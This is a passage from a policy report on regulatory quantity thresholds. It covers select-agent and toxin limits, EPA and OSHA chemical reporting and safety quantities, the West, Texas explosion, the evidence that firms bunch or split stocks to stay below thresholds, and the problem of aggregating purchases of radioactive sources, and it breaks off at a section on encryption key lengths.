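The Federal Select Agent Program treats an obviously split shipment as a single transfer. If a sender ships three small packages to the same recipient on the same day, and together they exceed the limit, the recipient must be registered. A second order a week later is harder to judge, and the program allows the sender to fill it if the sender believes that the recipient needs more so soon and has no concern that the recipient is stockpiling.

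The records only partly solve the problem of one person buying from several vendors. Each vendor keeps its own records, and a statement from the recipient can be enough to document the need. Nobody adds up what one person has bought from different companies unless CDC asks for the records and compares them. The records are probably more useful for tracing a suspicious buyer than for stopping one, although having to give a name and an institution must deter some people. The duty to keep records is a small burden, and without it a transfer below the limit might leave no record at all.

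### Why living agents have no exempt amount

The rules apply to any amount of Ebola virus or plague bacteria. HHS can exempt a weakened strain that does not pose a severe threat, but that exemption depends on the strain, not the amount.

Weight limits work better for toxins than for living agents because living agents multiply. Pillai and colleagues point out that toxins do not replicate or pass from person to person. Limiting the weight of a toxin therefore also limits the possible harm. A sample of bacteria can grow and some infections can spread, so the initial weight is a poor guide to the eventual harm. Copying creates a similar difficulty for AI models.

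The rules cover both botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it. An investigator can have up to 1 milligram of the toxin without registering, but must register to keep any living culture of the bacteria for research. CDC asked in 2020 whether to remove the bacteria from the list, since they do not normally cause disease themselves, but it kept them there because of the toxin they produce. The weight limits also do not apply to recombinant or synthetic genetic material that can direct the production of a listed toxin, so any amount of it is subject to the rules.

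For living agents, exemption depends on viability, meaning the ability to replicate. A laboratory can treat a sample as exempt once it has killed the agent by a procedure that tests have shown to work. HHS tightened this requirement in 2017 because the Defense Department had inadvertently sent out potentially live anthrax samples in 2015 after failed attempts to kill the bacteria.

Commenters asked HHS whether a sample had to be free of every living organism, or whether a large reduction or a negative test would be enough. HHS answered that nobody could demonstrate complete sterility, because tests have detection limits and examine only part of the material. It expected the remaining risk to be "as low as realistically possible". The exempt amount of a living agent is zero, but a laboratory cannot confirm that none remains, so HHS had to rely on something closer to what Diver would call a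 standard. Each laboratory validates its own procedure, and the program's inspectors check that it has done so and may review the data.

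## Reporting and safety quantities for hazardous chemicals

Industrial plants hold hazardous chemicals by the ton, and in the United States one tank can come under several laws, each with its own threshold. This is true of ammonia, which cold-storage warehouses use as a refrigerant and farmers inject into soil as fertilizer, and of chlorine, which water utilities use as a disinfectant. If a tank breaks, either chemical escapes as a gas that can kill people downwind.

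### Four thresholds for one chemical

The Superfund law of 1980, which pays to clean up abandoned waste sites, also requires companies to report spills above a threshold called the reportable quantity. This is 100 pounds (45 kilograms) for ammonia and 10 pounds for chlorine. Once that much has escaped within 24 hours, the person in charge must immediately call the National Response Center, a federal hotline. Failing to call can be a crime. The spill rules in *40 CFR Pt. 302* (2025) also encourage honesty by barring prosecutors from using the report against the person who made it, except in a case about perjury or a false statement.

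Congress added planning quantities in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, a site that has at least the planning quantity of a listed chemical must notify state and local officials, who must plan for an accident there.

In 1990 Congress told two agencies to write rules on preventing chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, wrote the process safety management rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the risk management program rule, which protects people and the environment outside the facility.

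| Threshold | Ammonia | Chlorine | What counts toward it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable quantity | 100 lb | 10 lb | Amount released in 24 hours | Report the spill at once |
| Planning quantity | 500 lb | 100 lb | Amount on the site at one time | Notify emergency planners |
| OSHA process safety quantity | 10,000 lb | 1,500 lb | Amount in one process | Analyze hazards, train workers, maintain equipment |
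| EPA risk management quantity | 10,000 lb | 2,500 lb | Amount in one process | Similar measures, plus a worst-case estimate and a plan filed with EPA |

Duties become heavier as quantities rise, but the thresholds do not all count the same thing. Suppose a site has two 6,000-pound ammonia tanks at opposite ends. The planners count 12,000 pounds. OSHA and EPA count two processes of 6,000 pounds, both below their thresholds. If a pipe connects the tanks, or if they are close enough for one accident to involve both, the agencies count one process of 12,000 pounds. This aggregation rule reflects the danger fairly well, and it gives operators a reason to keep tanks small and far apart.

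OSHA and EPA often set different thresholds for the same chemical. DOE (1996), a comparison from the US Department of Energy, gives OSHA's threshold for bromine as 1,500 pounds and EPA's as 10,000. For boron trifluoride, a toxic gas, OSHA's is 250 pounds and EPA's is 5,000. Much of the difference is probably because OSHA's thresholds protect workers, who may be a few meters from a leak, while EPA's protect neighbors, who may be hundreds of meters away.

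### How EPA sets a reportable quantity

Congress set a default reportable quantity of one pound for every substance on the Superfund list, unless the Clean Water Act had already set another, and authorized EPA to adjust these quantities. EPA's *Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology* explains that the defaults often do not reflect a substance's relative hazard, and that adjusting them spares companies and emergency staff from dealing with reports of minor spills.

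The adjusted quantity is always 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds. EPA scores each substance on six criteria: toxicity to fish and other aquatic life, short-term toxicity to mammals, long-term toxicity, ignitability, reactivity, and potential to cause cancer. Each score corresponds to one of the five quantities. *Five Components of the Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology* contains the full scales, three of which are:

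| Reportable quantity | Oral dose that kills half the test animals | Concentration in water that kills half the test fish | Long-term toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lb | under 0.1 mg/kg | under 0.1 mg/L | 81–100 |
| 10 lb | 0.1–1 mg/kg | 0.1–1 mg/L | 41–80 |
| 100 lb | 1–10 mg/kg | 1–10 mg/L | 21–40 |
| 1,000 lb | 10–100 mg/kg | 10–100 mg/L | 6–20 |
| 5,000 lb | 100–500 mg/kg | 100–500 mg/L | 1–5 |

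The long-term score multiplies two ratings, each from 1 to 10. The first is higher when a smaller daily dose causes harm. The second measures the severity of the effect, from a biochemical change without visible damage (1) to death (10). For carcinogens, EPA sets the reportable quantity at 1, 10 or 100 pounds, based on the strength of the evidence and the substance's potency.

Suppose EPA scored tarvene, the invented solvent. A dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half of the rats that swallow it, which corresponds to a quantity of 1,000 pounds. A concentration of 5 milligrams per liter of water kills half of the minnows exposed to it, which corresponds to 100 pounds. Its vapor can ignite at 120°F (49°C), which corresponds to 5,000 pounds. Its long-term ratings of 3 for dose and 6 for effect multiply to a score of 18, which corresponds to 1,000 pounds. EPA would take the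 lowest of these quantities, 100 pounds.

EPA then generally raises the reportable quantity by one level if bacteria, water or sunlight quickly break down the spilled chemical into something less hazardous. For water or sunlight, "quickly" means that half of the chemical is gone within five days. If tarvene broke down this way, its reportable quantity would rise from 100 to 1,000 pounds. If it instead turned into a more hazardous substance with a reportable quantity of 10 pounds, tarvene's quantity would also be 10 pounds.

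Taking the lowest score can produce a threshold that has little to do with the danger most people associate with a chemical. The reactivity scale uses ammonia as an example of a moderate reaction with water, which corresponds to a threshold of 5,000 pounds. Ammonia's actual threshold is 100 pounds, probably because of its toxicity to fish, since it is on the Superfund list because of the Clean Water Act.

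These thresholds are based on harm, but less directly than the limits on toxins. HHS estimated how many people a given amount of ricin could expose to a dangerous dose. EPA used hazard data to rank chemicals, but did not estimate how many people or fish 100 pounds of any of them would kill. It set the scale, from 1 to 5,000 pounds, by judging which spills should be reported.

EPA relied more on calculation to set reporting quantities for radioactive substances. For each of 757 substances, it used cautious assumptions to estimate how much would have to escape to give one person a specified dose, with separate estimates for air, water, food and direct exposure. It took the lowest of the four results and rounded it down to a power of ten. Where no published intake limit existed, EPA chose one curie (a unit of radioactivity), because that was the middle category and 91 percent of the substances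 it had examined had quantities at least that high.

### Who supplies the data

A 1990 law added 47 individual air pollutants to the Superfund list, each with the default reportable quantity of one pound. EPA's *Reportable Quantity Adjustments* (1995) replaced those defaults, in some cases with higher figures than EPA had first proposed. EPA had proposed 100 pounds for the solvent m-xylene, based on tests on fish other than its two preferred species. Several commenters paid for new tests on fathead minnows, a preferred species, and EPA raised the figure to 1,000 pounds. After reviewing comments, it also raised its proposed figures for dimethylformamide from 10 to 100 pounds and for titanium tetrachloride from 100 to 1,000 pounds.

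All three changes raised the thresholds. Manufacturers have a reason to pay for a test that might relax a threshold, but hardly anyone has a comparable reason to pay for one that might tighten it. In the same rule, EPA gave methylene diphenyl diisocyanate, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, the maximum threshold of 5,000 pounds while it was still evaluating whether the chemical could cause cancer. The threshold for a carcinogen cannot exceed 100 pounds. All 84 commenters on the chemical had supported the higher threshold, and EPA promised to propose another change if the evaluation showed that one was needed.

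Even so, the strict default has the advantage of giving companies a reason to want the evidence collected, because they have to report spills of one pound until EPA acts. 1-Bromopropane, a solvent that EPA added to its list of hazardous air pollutants in January 2022, still had the default reportable quantity of one pound in the 2025 regulations.

EPA also used the scale in a 2024 water pollution rule, whose appendix, reprinted by J. J. Keller (2024), has the same five levels and toxicity bands. The rule can require plants near water to plan for a worst-case spill if they hold at least 1,000 times a chemical's reportable quantity (100,000 pounds for ammonia). Because the threshold is a multiple of the reportable quantity, any error in the original scoring is also multiplied by 1,000.

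### Mixtures and concentrations

The spill rules treat a mixture differently depending on whether the person in charge knows its composition. Xylene is usually a mixture of three forms, with reportable quantities of 1,000 pounds for m-xylene, 1,000 for o-xylene and 100 for p-xylene. If a tank leaks 900 pounds of m-xylene, 900 of o-xylene and 90 of p-xylene, and the operator knows these amounts, the 1,890-pound spill doesn't have to be reported, because each form is below its own threshold. If the operator doesn't know the composition, a spill of 100 pounds must be reported, which gives companies a reason to find out what is in their tanks.

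The rule for radioactive mixtures is stricter. The operator divides the amount of each substance by its reportable quantity, adds the results, and must report the release if the total is one or more. Under that formula, a spill of three xylenes, each at 0.9 of its reportable quantity, would total 2.7. There is no obvious reason to add up the ingredients of a toxic spill only when they are radioactive, especially when they are as chemically similar as the xylenes.

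For planning quantities, the eCFR gives many solids two thresholds: a lower one for fine powder, solutions and molten material, and 10,000 pounds for other forms, which are unlikely to drift into nearby communities. According to EPA's *List of Lists*, the operator multiplies the weight of a molten solid by 0.3, and of a dissolved one by 0.2, before comparing it with the lower threshold. If that threshold is 500 pounds, 2,000 pounds in solution counts as 400 and falls below it, while 600 pounds of powder exceeds it. Mixtures with 1 percent or less of the chemical do not count.

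OSHA and EPA set different concentration and weight thresholds for ammonia dissolved in water. OSHA's *Appendix A to § 1910.119* covers solutions of more than 44 percent ammonia in quantities of 15,000 pounds or more. EPA's risk management list covers solutions of 20 percent or more, starting at 20,000 pounds. A plant can therefore hold any amount of a 19 percent solution without coming under either entry.

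Most entries on OSHA's list give no concentration. For years OSHA counted these chemicals only if they were at least as concentrated as commercial grades. In 2015 it began counting them at concentrations of 1 percent or more, except in mixtures that give off little vapor, and OSHA (2016) reissued the policy in a revised memorandum. The new policy could bring a plant under the process safety rule even if neither the plant nor the published quantities had changed.

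### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer warehouse in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home and an apartment building and badly damaged nearby schools.

The West Fertilizer Company stored enough ammonia to exceed EPA's risk management threshold and had filed the required plan with the agency. The plan treated an ammonia leak as the worst case. It did not have to cover ammonium nitrate, because that chemical was not on EPA's list. OSHA's process safety list also omitted ammonium nitrate, though it included two related compounds, ammonium perchlorate and ammonium permanganate, with thresholds of 7,500 pounds each.

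EPA had chosen substances for its list mainly because they could form a toxic or flammable cloud. Ammonium nitrate is a solid of fairly low toxicity that does not itself burn, but it can explode when a fire heats or contaminates it. Because it was not on the list, lowering the threshold for any listed chemical would have made no difference. Farmers and miners had used ammonium nitrate for decades, and its danger had been known since at least 1947, when a ship loaded with it exploded at Texas City and killed almost 600 people.

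Other rules applied but did not prevent the disaster. OSHA's standard for storing 1,000 pounds or more of ammonium nitrate was in a regulation titled "Explosives and blasting agents", where a fertilizer dealer might not think to look. The company had also told state and local authorities, under the general inventory provisions of the 1986 law, that it held up to 270 tons, but that report did not adequately warn the volunteer firefighters about the explosion risk.

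The Clean Air Act also has a general duty clause, which requires operators to handle extremely hazardous substances safely in any quantity, whether or not EPA has listed them, but does not require anyone to file a plan. Inspectors would have had to find the plant and recognize the danger themselves, whereas the company would have had to describe the danger to them if the chemical had been listed and the amount had exceeded its threshold.

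The Superfund list and the risk management list have opposite defaults. A new air pollutant joins the Superfund list automatically with a one-pound reporting threshold, which applies until EPA sets a different one. A chemical missing from the risk management list triggers no planning duty until EPA completes a rule to add it, and the companies that hold it have no reason to speed up the rulemaking. The Superfund approach would be too burdensome for the risk management program because its duties are so heavy, but EPA could have required a short notification for unlisted chemicals known to explode.

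In August 2013 President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules. EPA considered adding ammonium nitrate to its list but did not. The Chemical Safety Board left the cause of the fire undetermined, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives later announced, in 2016, that someone had set it deliberately. The cause matters for rules about preventing fires but much less for the list, since a planner who knew about the ammonium nitrate would have had reason to keep firefighters and a nursing home away from it either way.

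### Revisions by agencies and by Congress

Congress has more than once changed who must comply without changing the quantities. In 1999 it removed fuels such as propane from the risk management program when a site uses them as fuel or sells them at retail. On farms, manure from a large number of animals can release more than 100 pounds of ammonia a day, which is the reportable quantity. EPA exempted most of these emissions from spill reporting in 2008, a court struck down the exemption in 2017, and Congress restored it in 2018, all without changing the reportable quantity.

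The 1986 law also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that plants release each year. Most covered plants report if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. These thresholds are based on how much a plant handles, as a proxy for how much might escape. EPA can revise them, but the law requires any new threshold to still cover a substantial majority of the chemical's total releases from covered plants.

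In 1999 EPA used this power to lower the thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The new threshold was 100 pounds for some of these chemicals, 10 pounds for the most persistent, and 0.1 grams for dioxins. Small releases of these chemicals matter more because they add to what is already there.

EPA loosened its reporting rules in December 2006. Plants could already file a short form, which gave no release figures, for a chemical if they handled at most 500 pounds of it as waste per year. EPA raised this limit to 5,000 pounds for most chemicals, provided that the plant released no more than 2,000 pounds. It also allowed the short form for most of the persistent chemicals if the plant released none. Plants still had to file, but neighbors could no longer learn how much those using the short form had released. A dozen states sued, and in March 2009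 Congress restored the old rules through a provision in a spending law.

Congress itself set the reporting threshold for PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals found in products such as firefighting foam and nonstick coatings. A defense law of December 2019 added more than 150 of them to the Toxics Release Inventory, with a threshold of 100 pounds each. EPA initially let plants ignore PFAS in mixtures below a set concentration, usually 1 percent. Many products contain PFAS only at low concentrations, so a plant could handle well over 100 pounds without counting any of it. EPA removed the exemption in October 2023, which probably affected some plants more than a lower threshold would have.

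### Changes to the risk management program since 2017

EPA's risk management program has kept the same quantities for ammonia and chlorine since the 1990s, but the duties attached to them have changed with each recent administration. EPA issued stricter requirements in January 2017, partly in response to the West explosion. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency paused key provisions, most of which never took effect, and rescinded or modified some of the measures in 2019. It restored many of them in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and in February 2026 it proposed undoing much of that rule. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that each round has led to lawsuits from industry, states or environmental groups, most of which are still pending but dormant.

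EPA's February proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change the rules on outside audits, worker participation, public information, backup power and ten other subjects. EPA estimates that it would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. About $169 million of the savings would come from eliminating some plants' cost of adopting safer technology.

EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the existing requirements have reduced accidents or would do so. That test is hard to meet for a program aimed at rare disasters, because most plants never have a major accident, with or without a given safety measure, and many years could pass before an effect appeared in the data. The test is even harder to meet because most of the 2017 requirements never took effect and many of the 2024 ones have not begun. EPA has a better argument where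 its requirements merely duplicate OSHA's, since a plant gains little from documenting the same precaution twice.

EPA extended the comment period to May 11, 2026. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule later in the year. The timing matters to companies because several of the 2024 duties are due to begin in May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The proposal covers 14 subjects but not the list of substances or their quantities, so ammonium nitrate would remain outside the program.

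## How firms respond to a threshold: evidence of bunching and splitting

A plant with 10,500 pounds of ammonia in one process has to follow both OSHA's process safety rule and EPA's risk management rule, while a plant with 9,900 pounds has to follow neither. The first plant's manager therefore has a good reason to get rid of 600 pounds. If many managers do the same, an unusual number of plants will hold just under the threshold amount, which economists call bunching. There were too few missile designs to measure bunching well, but there are enough factories.

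### How bunching is measured

Economists first developed the method to study taxes. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews its spread to other fields and distinguishes two kinds of incentive. At a kink, the burden from each additional unit changes, as it would if the tarvene law imposed a fee for every kilogram above 500. At a notch, the total burden jumps, because the whole duty applies from the 500th kilogram. Most thresholds for dangerous goods are notches.

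A notch should produce a cluster on one side and a gap on the other. A site that would have held 510 kilograms of tarvene can easily drop to 499, while a site that needs 5,000 will put up with the duty. To measure the effect, researchers sort the sites into narrow bands by size, set aside the bands near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve estimates how many sites each band would contain if the threshold did not exist. With invented figures for tarvene, the comparison might look like this:

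| Stock of tarvene | Sites expected from the curve | Sites counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400–449 kg | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 450–499 kg | 100 | 165 | +65 |
| 500–549 kg | 91 | 39 | −52 |
| 550–599 kg | 83 | 70 | −13 |
| 600–649 kg | 76 | 76 | 0 |

There are 65 more sites than expected just below the threshold and 65 fewer just above it. This suggests that about 65 sites, over a third of the 174 expected between 500 and 599 kilograms, cut their stocks to avoid the duty.

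The estimate depends on how accurately researchers draw the curve. People like to order and report round amounts, so some clustering near 500 might occur without any law. A firm that stays small this year to avoid a duty will probably also be smaller in five years, when it might otherwise have grown far past the threshold. The rule would then also change the distant bands that researchers use to draw the curve. The method also requires data on both sides of the threshold, which is a serious problem when firms below it don't have to report anything.

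### What a cluster can conceal

Even a well-measured cluster doesn't show how the firms got there. Some may have actually cut their use of the chemical, for instance by redesigning a process, while others may have changed only their paperwork. In 2019, ExxonMobil amended a permit for a chemical plant in Baton Rouge to remove equipment that had already shut down permanently. An amendment like that lowers the plant's permitted emissions without reducing its actual emissions.

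A firm can also split its stock among several tanks, sites or companies, or report a false number. Real reductions, paperwork changes and splitting can all be legal, but they look the same as false reports in a chart of reported quantities.

Researchers need a second source of information to distinguish the ways firms respond to a threshold. If permitted emissions fall and measured emissions don't, the firm probably changed only its permit. If a firm split its operations to stay below the threshold, there may be small new sites with the same owner. False reports are the hardest to find because someone usually has to inspect the plant or measure its emissions independently.

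In some settings, bunching below a threshold cannot reflect a real reduction. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for a toxic spill must hire a licensed contractor to score its severity, and the score determines how closely the government oversees the cleanup. Marion and West (2023), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, found that scores bunch substantially just below the thresholds for oversight, and concluded that contractors favor the clients who pay them. The contractor's score does not change the amount of contamination. Whether a generous score counts as false reporting depends on how much judgment the scoring allows, which cannot be determined from the distribution of scores.

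### Air pollution permits

The largest dataset on bunching around environmental thresholds comes from Clean Air Act permits. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, preliminary slides, September 2025) analyzes permits for 46,348 facilities in nine states, and about half of the records come from Illinois. These permits limit air pollution, so they are not evidence about how much ammonia or chlorine a plant stores.

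The metric is a plant's potential to emit, in tons of a pollutant per year. Engineers calculate it unit by unit from the plant's design, its pollution controls and any limits on its hours of operation. A plant at or above the threshold is a major source and faces tighter emission standards and more frequent permit renewals. In areas that fail federal air quality standards, it may also have to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere to offset its own emissions. The usual threshold is 100 tons, but it is 25 in some areas with very polluted air and 10 in the air district around Los Angeles.

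Facilities cluster below all three limits. A general preference for round numbers is a less likely explanation, because the cluster's location changes with the legal limit. Plants also have a reason to stay below the limits. Ozaltun and colleagues combined inspections, certifications, violations and penalties into one index of enforcement, which was about half a standard deviation higher for major sources.

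They then estimated the size of the gap with a model in which each plant chooses how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing pollution. A major source pays a fixed cost and a higher cost per ton. In the model, no plant would choose a potential to emit between 100 and about 124 tons, because a plant that would otherwise be slightly above 100 does better by staying at the limit. Becoming a major source is worthwhile only for a considerably larger plant. Some real permits do fall inside the gap, and the model accounts for them by allowing a plant's potential to emit to miss its target, typically by around 8 percent.

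Ozaltun and colleagues describe many of these firms as shrinking to avoid regulation, and they consider the permit figure hard but not impossible to manipulate. But plants near the thresholds emitted only about a fifth of their potential. A plant with the potential to emit 110 tons might emit 22. Its owner could accept a legal limit on operating hours, lower the permitted figure to 99 tons, and still emit 22, so the 11-ton reduction would not make the air cleaner. The limit would still have some value, because the plant could no longer expand its hours without a new permit.

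Ozaltun and colleagues plan to use the same model to compare the threshold with alternatives, including treating every plant as a minor source, treating every plant as a major source, and moving the limit. The comparison could show whether the threshold is worth having. Their September 2025 slides list the results as forthcoming.

### Disappearing from the toxics record

Right-to-know reporting provides more direct evidence about chemicals. A plant's releases of a chemical appear in the Toxics Release Inventory only in years when it handles more of the chemical than the reporting threshold. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, just under the threshold of 10,000, and releases 1,900. Total releases in the public record will fall by 2,000 pounds, although the plant's actual releases fell by only 100.

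Federal data can't show how often this happens, because a plant that stops reporting a chemical might have stopped using it entirely. Massachusetts also required plants to report how much they used, and its form included an optional question about why a plant had stopped reporting a chemical. Plants stopped reporting a chemical in 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999, and they answered the question in 1,271 of them. In 844 of those, about two-thirds, the plant was still using the chemical in an amount below the threshold. The plant had substituted another chemical or eliminated the use without a substitute in only 147.

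Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these data to estimate that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts could come from plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold. The calculation first predicts why the remaining plants stopped reporting, mainly from how close to the threshold they had been and how much they had released. It then tries different assumptions about what they released afterwards:

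| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Declining at the average rate of plants still reporting | 36% |
| Unchanged from the last report | 31% |

People who add up the published figures make the first assumption, usually without noticing. The difference between 54 and 31 is 23 percentage points, or a little over 40 percent of the reported fall, and this is an upper limit. The share drops to about 15 percent if we count only the plants that explicitly gave the threshold as their reason.

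The assumption that releases stay unchanged has some support, although it sounds extreme. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later began reporting the chemical again, and its releases were on average 796 pounds higher than in its last report before the gap. These plants are not typical, since rising use of the chemical brought them back above the threshold.

The effect on comparisons between plants was larger. Bennear divided the plants into four equal groups by their reported releases and found that up to 45 percent could be in the wrong group. Errors were most common in the group that looked cleanest, where up to two-thirds of plants could be misplaced, compared with about a quarter in the group that looked dirtiest. The record is therefore fairly reliable for finding heavy polluters but often wrong about which plants are clean.

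None of this proves that plants deliberately stayed below the threshold. Chemical use rises and falls with business, so a plant that typically uses 10,400 pounds will sometimes drop below 10,000 without trying to, and plants near the threshold will do so more often than others. The motive makes no difference to readers of the public record, because the releases disappear from it either way. It matters more to legislators, who could discourage deliberate avoidance with a different rule but could address ordinary fluctuation only by lowering the threshold.

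The national figures could be better or worse than those for Massachusetts. Average reported releases per plant there were about a seventh of those elsewhere, so its plants may have been closer to the threshold, and the state also pushed them to use fewer toxic chemicals. Nationally, when EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of facilities reporting it rose from 1,997 to 8,444. Reported releases rose much less, from 374 million to 443 million pounds, and only about half of that increase came from facilities that had not reported the year before. These newly reporting facilities made up at least three-quarters of the total but accounted for less than 8 percent of the lead. The old threshold had missed most of the facilities but little of the lead, which is roughly what a reporting threshold is supposed to do, although the missing information may have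 mattered to people living near one of the 6,000 or so newly reporting facilities.

EPA expected the lower lead threshold to cost $80 million in its first year, so abolishing thresholds altogether would be expensive. Bennear's data suggest a cheaper improvement, which is to ask all plants that stop reporting a chemical whether they still use it. Massachusetts has also lowered its threshold for plants that make or process a "higher hazard substance" from 25,000 pounds a year to 1,000, according to the Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021). The state still warns in its *2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* that its thresholds leave the data incomplete.

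### Leaving the risk management program

Plants can leave EPA's risk management program by holding less of a chemical. EPA requires a plant whose only covered process falls below the threshold quantity to deregister within six months. EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013) lists a reduced inventory among the reasons a plant can select. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes plants registering and deregistering as their stocks move above and below the thresholds. Some plants probably leave by cutting their stocks but neglect to inform EPA. The Congressional Research Service's *RMP Facilities in the United States as of May 2005* gives this as one possible reason that plants fail to renew their plans.

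This shows that plants leave the program, but not how many cut their stocks to do so. EPA's program records cover plants above the thresholds, so they can't be used to count plants just below one, such as those holding 9,900 pounds of ammonia. A researcher could try to combine these records with state inventories under the 1986 right-to-know law, which cover smaller stocks. Bunching below the program's thresholds is plausible, but no one has measured it yet.

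Whether cutting the amount stored on site makes anyone safer depends on whether the plant also uses less chlorine. If it does, it needs fewer deliveries, and the risk falls both at the plant and on the road. If it uses as much as before, it needs more frequent deliveries. A hypothetical waterworks that uses 48,000 pounds of chlorine a year and keeps up to 4,000 on site needs at least 12 deliveries a year. If it cut its maximum to 2,000 pounds, below EPA's threshold of 2,500, its worst possible leak would be half as large, but it would need at least 24 deliveries. More deliveries mean more chances for a crash or a badly connected hose, although each delivery would carry less chlorine.

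This is probably safer for people living beside the waterworks, at least if the main danger was the failure of a full tank. People along the delivery route may be worse off, and the waterworks' accident plan was never designed to protect them. The total risk could rise or fall, depending on how often tanks fail compared with how often deliveries go wrong. A utility that replaces chlorine gas with bleach avoids most of this trade-off locally, but a factory still has to make the bleach, usually from chlorine.

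Dividing a stock among more sites has a similarly ambiguous effect on safety. Suppose one site with 12,000 pounds of ammonia has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak each year, and that such a leak would injure 100 people. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 a year. The owner then moves half of the ammonia to a second site. A leak at either site would now injure 50 people, and neither site is in the program. If each site has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, the expected number of injuries is still 2 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.1 a year, but the worst accident injures half as many people. If the owner stops the hazard analysis and training that the program required, and this doubles the chance of a leak at each site, the expected number rises to 0.2. The split helps only if the safety work continues or the second site has few neighbors.

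There is evidence that large firms move pollution when rules differ between places. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a CESifo working paper, found that firms with only some plants under the Clean Air Act's ozone rules offset reductions at those plants with increases at their unregulated ones, and moved some plants out of regulated areas. Those rules depend on location rather than quantity, so the finding does not carry over directly to a firm dividing its ammonia. It does show that counting reductions only at regulated plants can greatly exaggerate a rule's effect.

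### Adding up the parts

Regulators usually counter splitting with aggregation rules. For air permits, they generally treat equipment as one source if it is on adjacent land, under common control and in the same industrial group. A company therefore can't turn one major source into two minor ones by dividing a factory on a single site, though it might by building the second half in another town. Spill reporting rules aggregate over time, adding up releases within 24 hours, so a plant that leaks 90 pounds of ammonia on Monday and another 90 on Thursday is below the 100-pound threshold both times.

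Someone also has to add up the amounts, which is hard when a buyer makes separate purchases, as with exempt amounts of toxins. American rules on radioactive sources have had the same problem for years. Hospitals use these sources to treat cancer, and manufacturers use them to sterilize medical instruments. The fear is that someone will put the material in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it.

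The IAEA ranks quantities of radioactive material in five categories, from 1 (the most dangerous) to 5, and considers the first three dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) adopted the IAEA's numbers and applied special security requirements to categories 1 and 2. Category 3 material requires a license but has lighter controls, and the national system that tracks sources does not include it. Someone might therefore be able to collect enough category 3 material to make a category 2 quantity.

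GAO's investigators found that a buyer could assemble a category 2 quantity of radioactive material through separate, smaller purchases. In the tests described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the licensing controls worked in two of three cases. In the third, the investigators secured commitments to buy several category 3 quantities that together amounted to category 2. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reported another successful test and concluded that this was still possible.

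GAO recommended that sellers confirm a buyer's license with the regulator before transferring category 3 material, that the tracking system include this material, and that licenses become harder to misuse. Confirming the license addresses fraud. Tracking comes closer to an aggregation rule because officials could use the records to add up separate purchases.

The NRC improved its screening in 2019 by updating its guidance to require officials to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask about security. GAO accepted this as meeting one of its recommendations. The other remedies stalled. In December 2021 the commissioners told their staff to draft a rule on verifying licenses, but did not ask them to add category 3 sources to the tracking system. The commissioners split two to two on the draft, and it failed in March 2024. GAO recorded no change in the NRC's position as of March 2026.

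In its reply to GAO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed that it had decided against security requirements to prevent people from aggregating category 3 sources to a category 2 quantity. It maintained that existing rules keep all categories secure, and cited a task force of experts from 14 federal agencies and one state organization, which found the current thresholds appropriate and saw no significant gaps beyond those the government was already addressing.

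GAO and the NRC disagree partly about which harm the threshold should reflect. GAO argues that even a single category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars in damage, mostly because people would have to leave the contaminated area and businesses would close. The NRC bases its security policy on health effects and does not count such losses. On that basis it can reasonably put category 3 below the threshold, just as HHS could set its toxin limits by casualties and disregard media attention.

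But the concern about aggregation remains whichever harm is chosen. The NRC itself considers a category 2 quantity dangerous enough to need special security, and the material is no less dangerous when it arrives in several deliveries. If the commissioners think the existing license checks are enough to stop a buyer from accumulating that much, GAO's two tests are fairly strong evidence that they are wrong. The 2019 guidance may have closed some of the gap that the first test exposed, but it was already three years old when GAO ran the second.

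The NRC has another chance to address this. In April 2026 it proposed *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2*, a broad revision of its security rules for larger quantities. A September schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final version for March 31, 2027.

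## Encryption key-length limits

The US government limited exports of encryption software by the length of the key, since software has no weight or range to measure. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1992 to 2000, American companies could easily export products with short keys but usually needed individual permission for longer ones. The government worried that its intelligence agencies would lose the ability to read foreign messages.

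### Why each bit doubles the work

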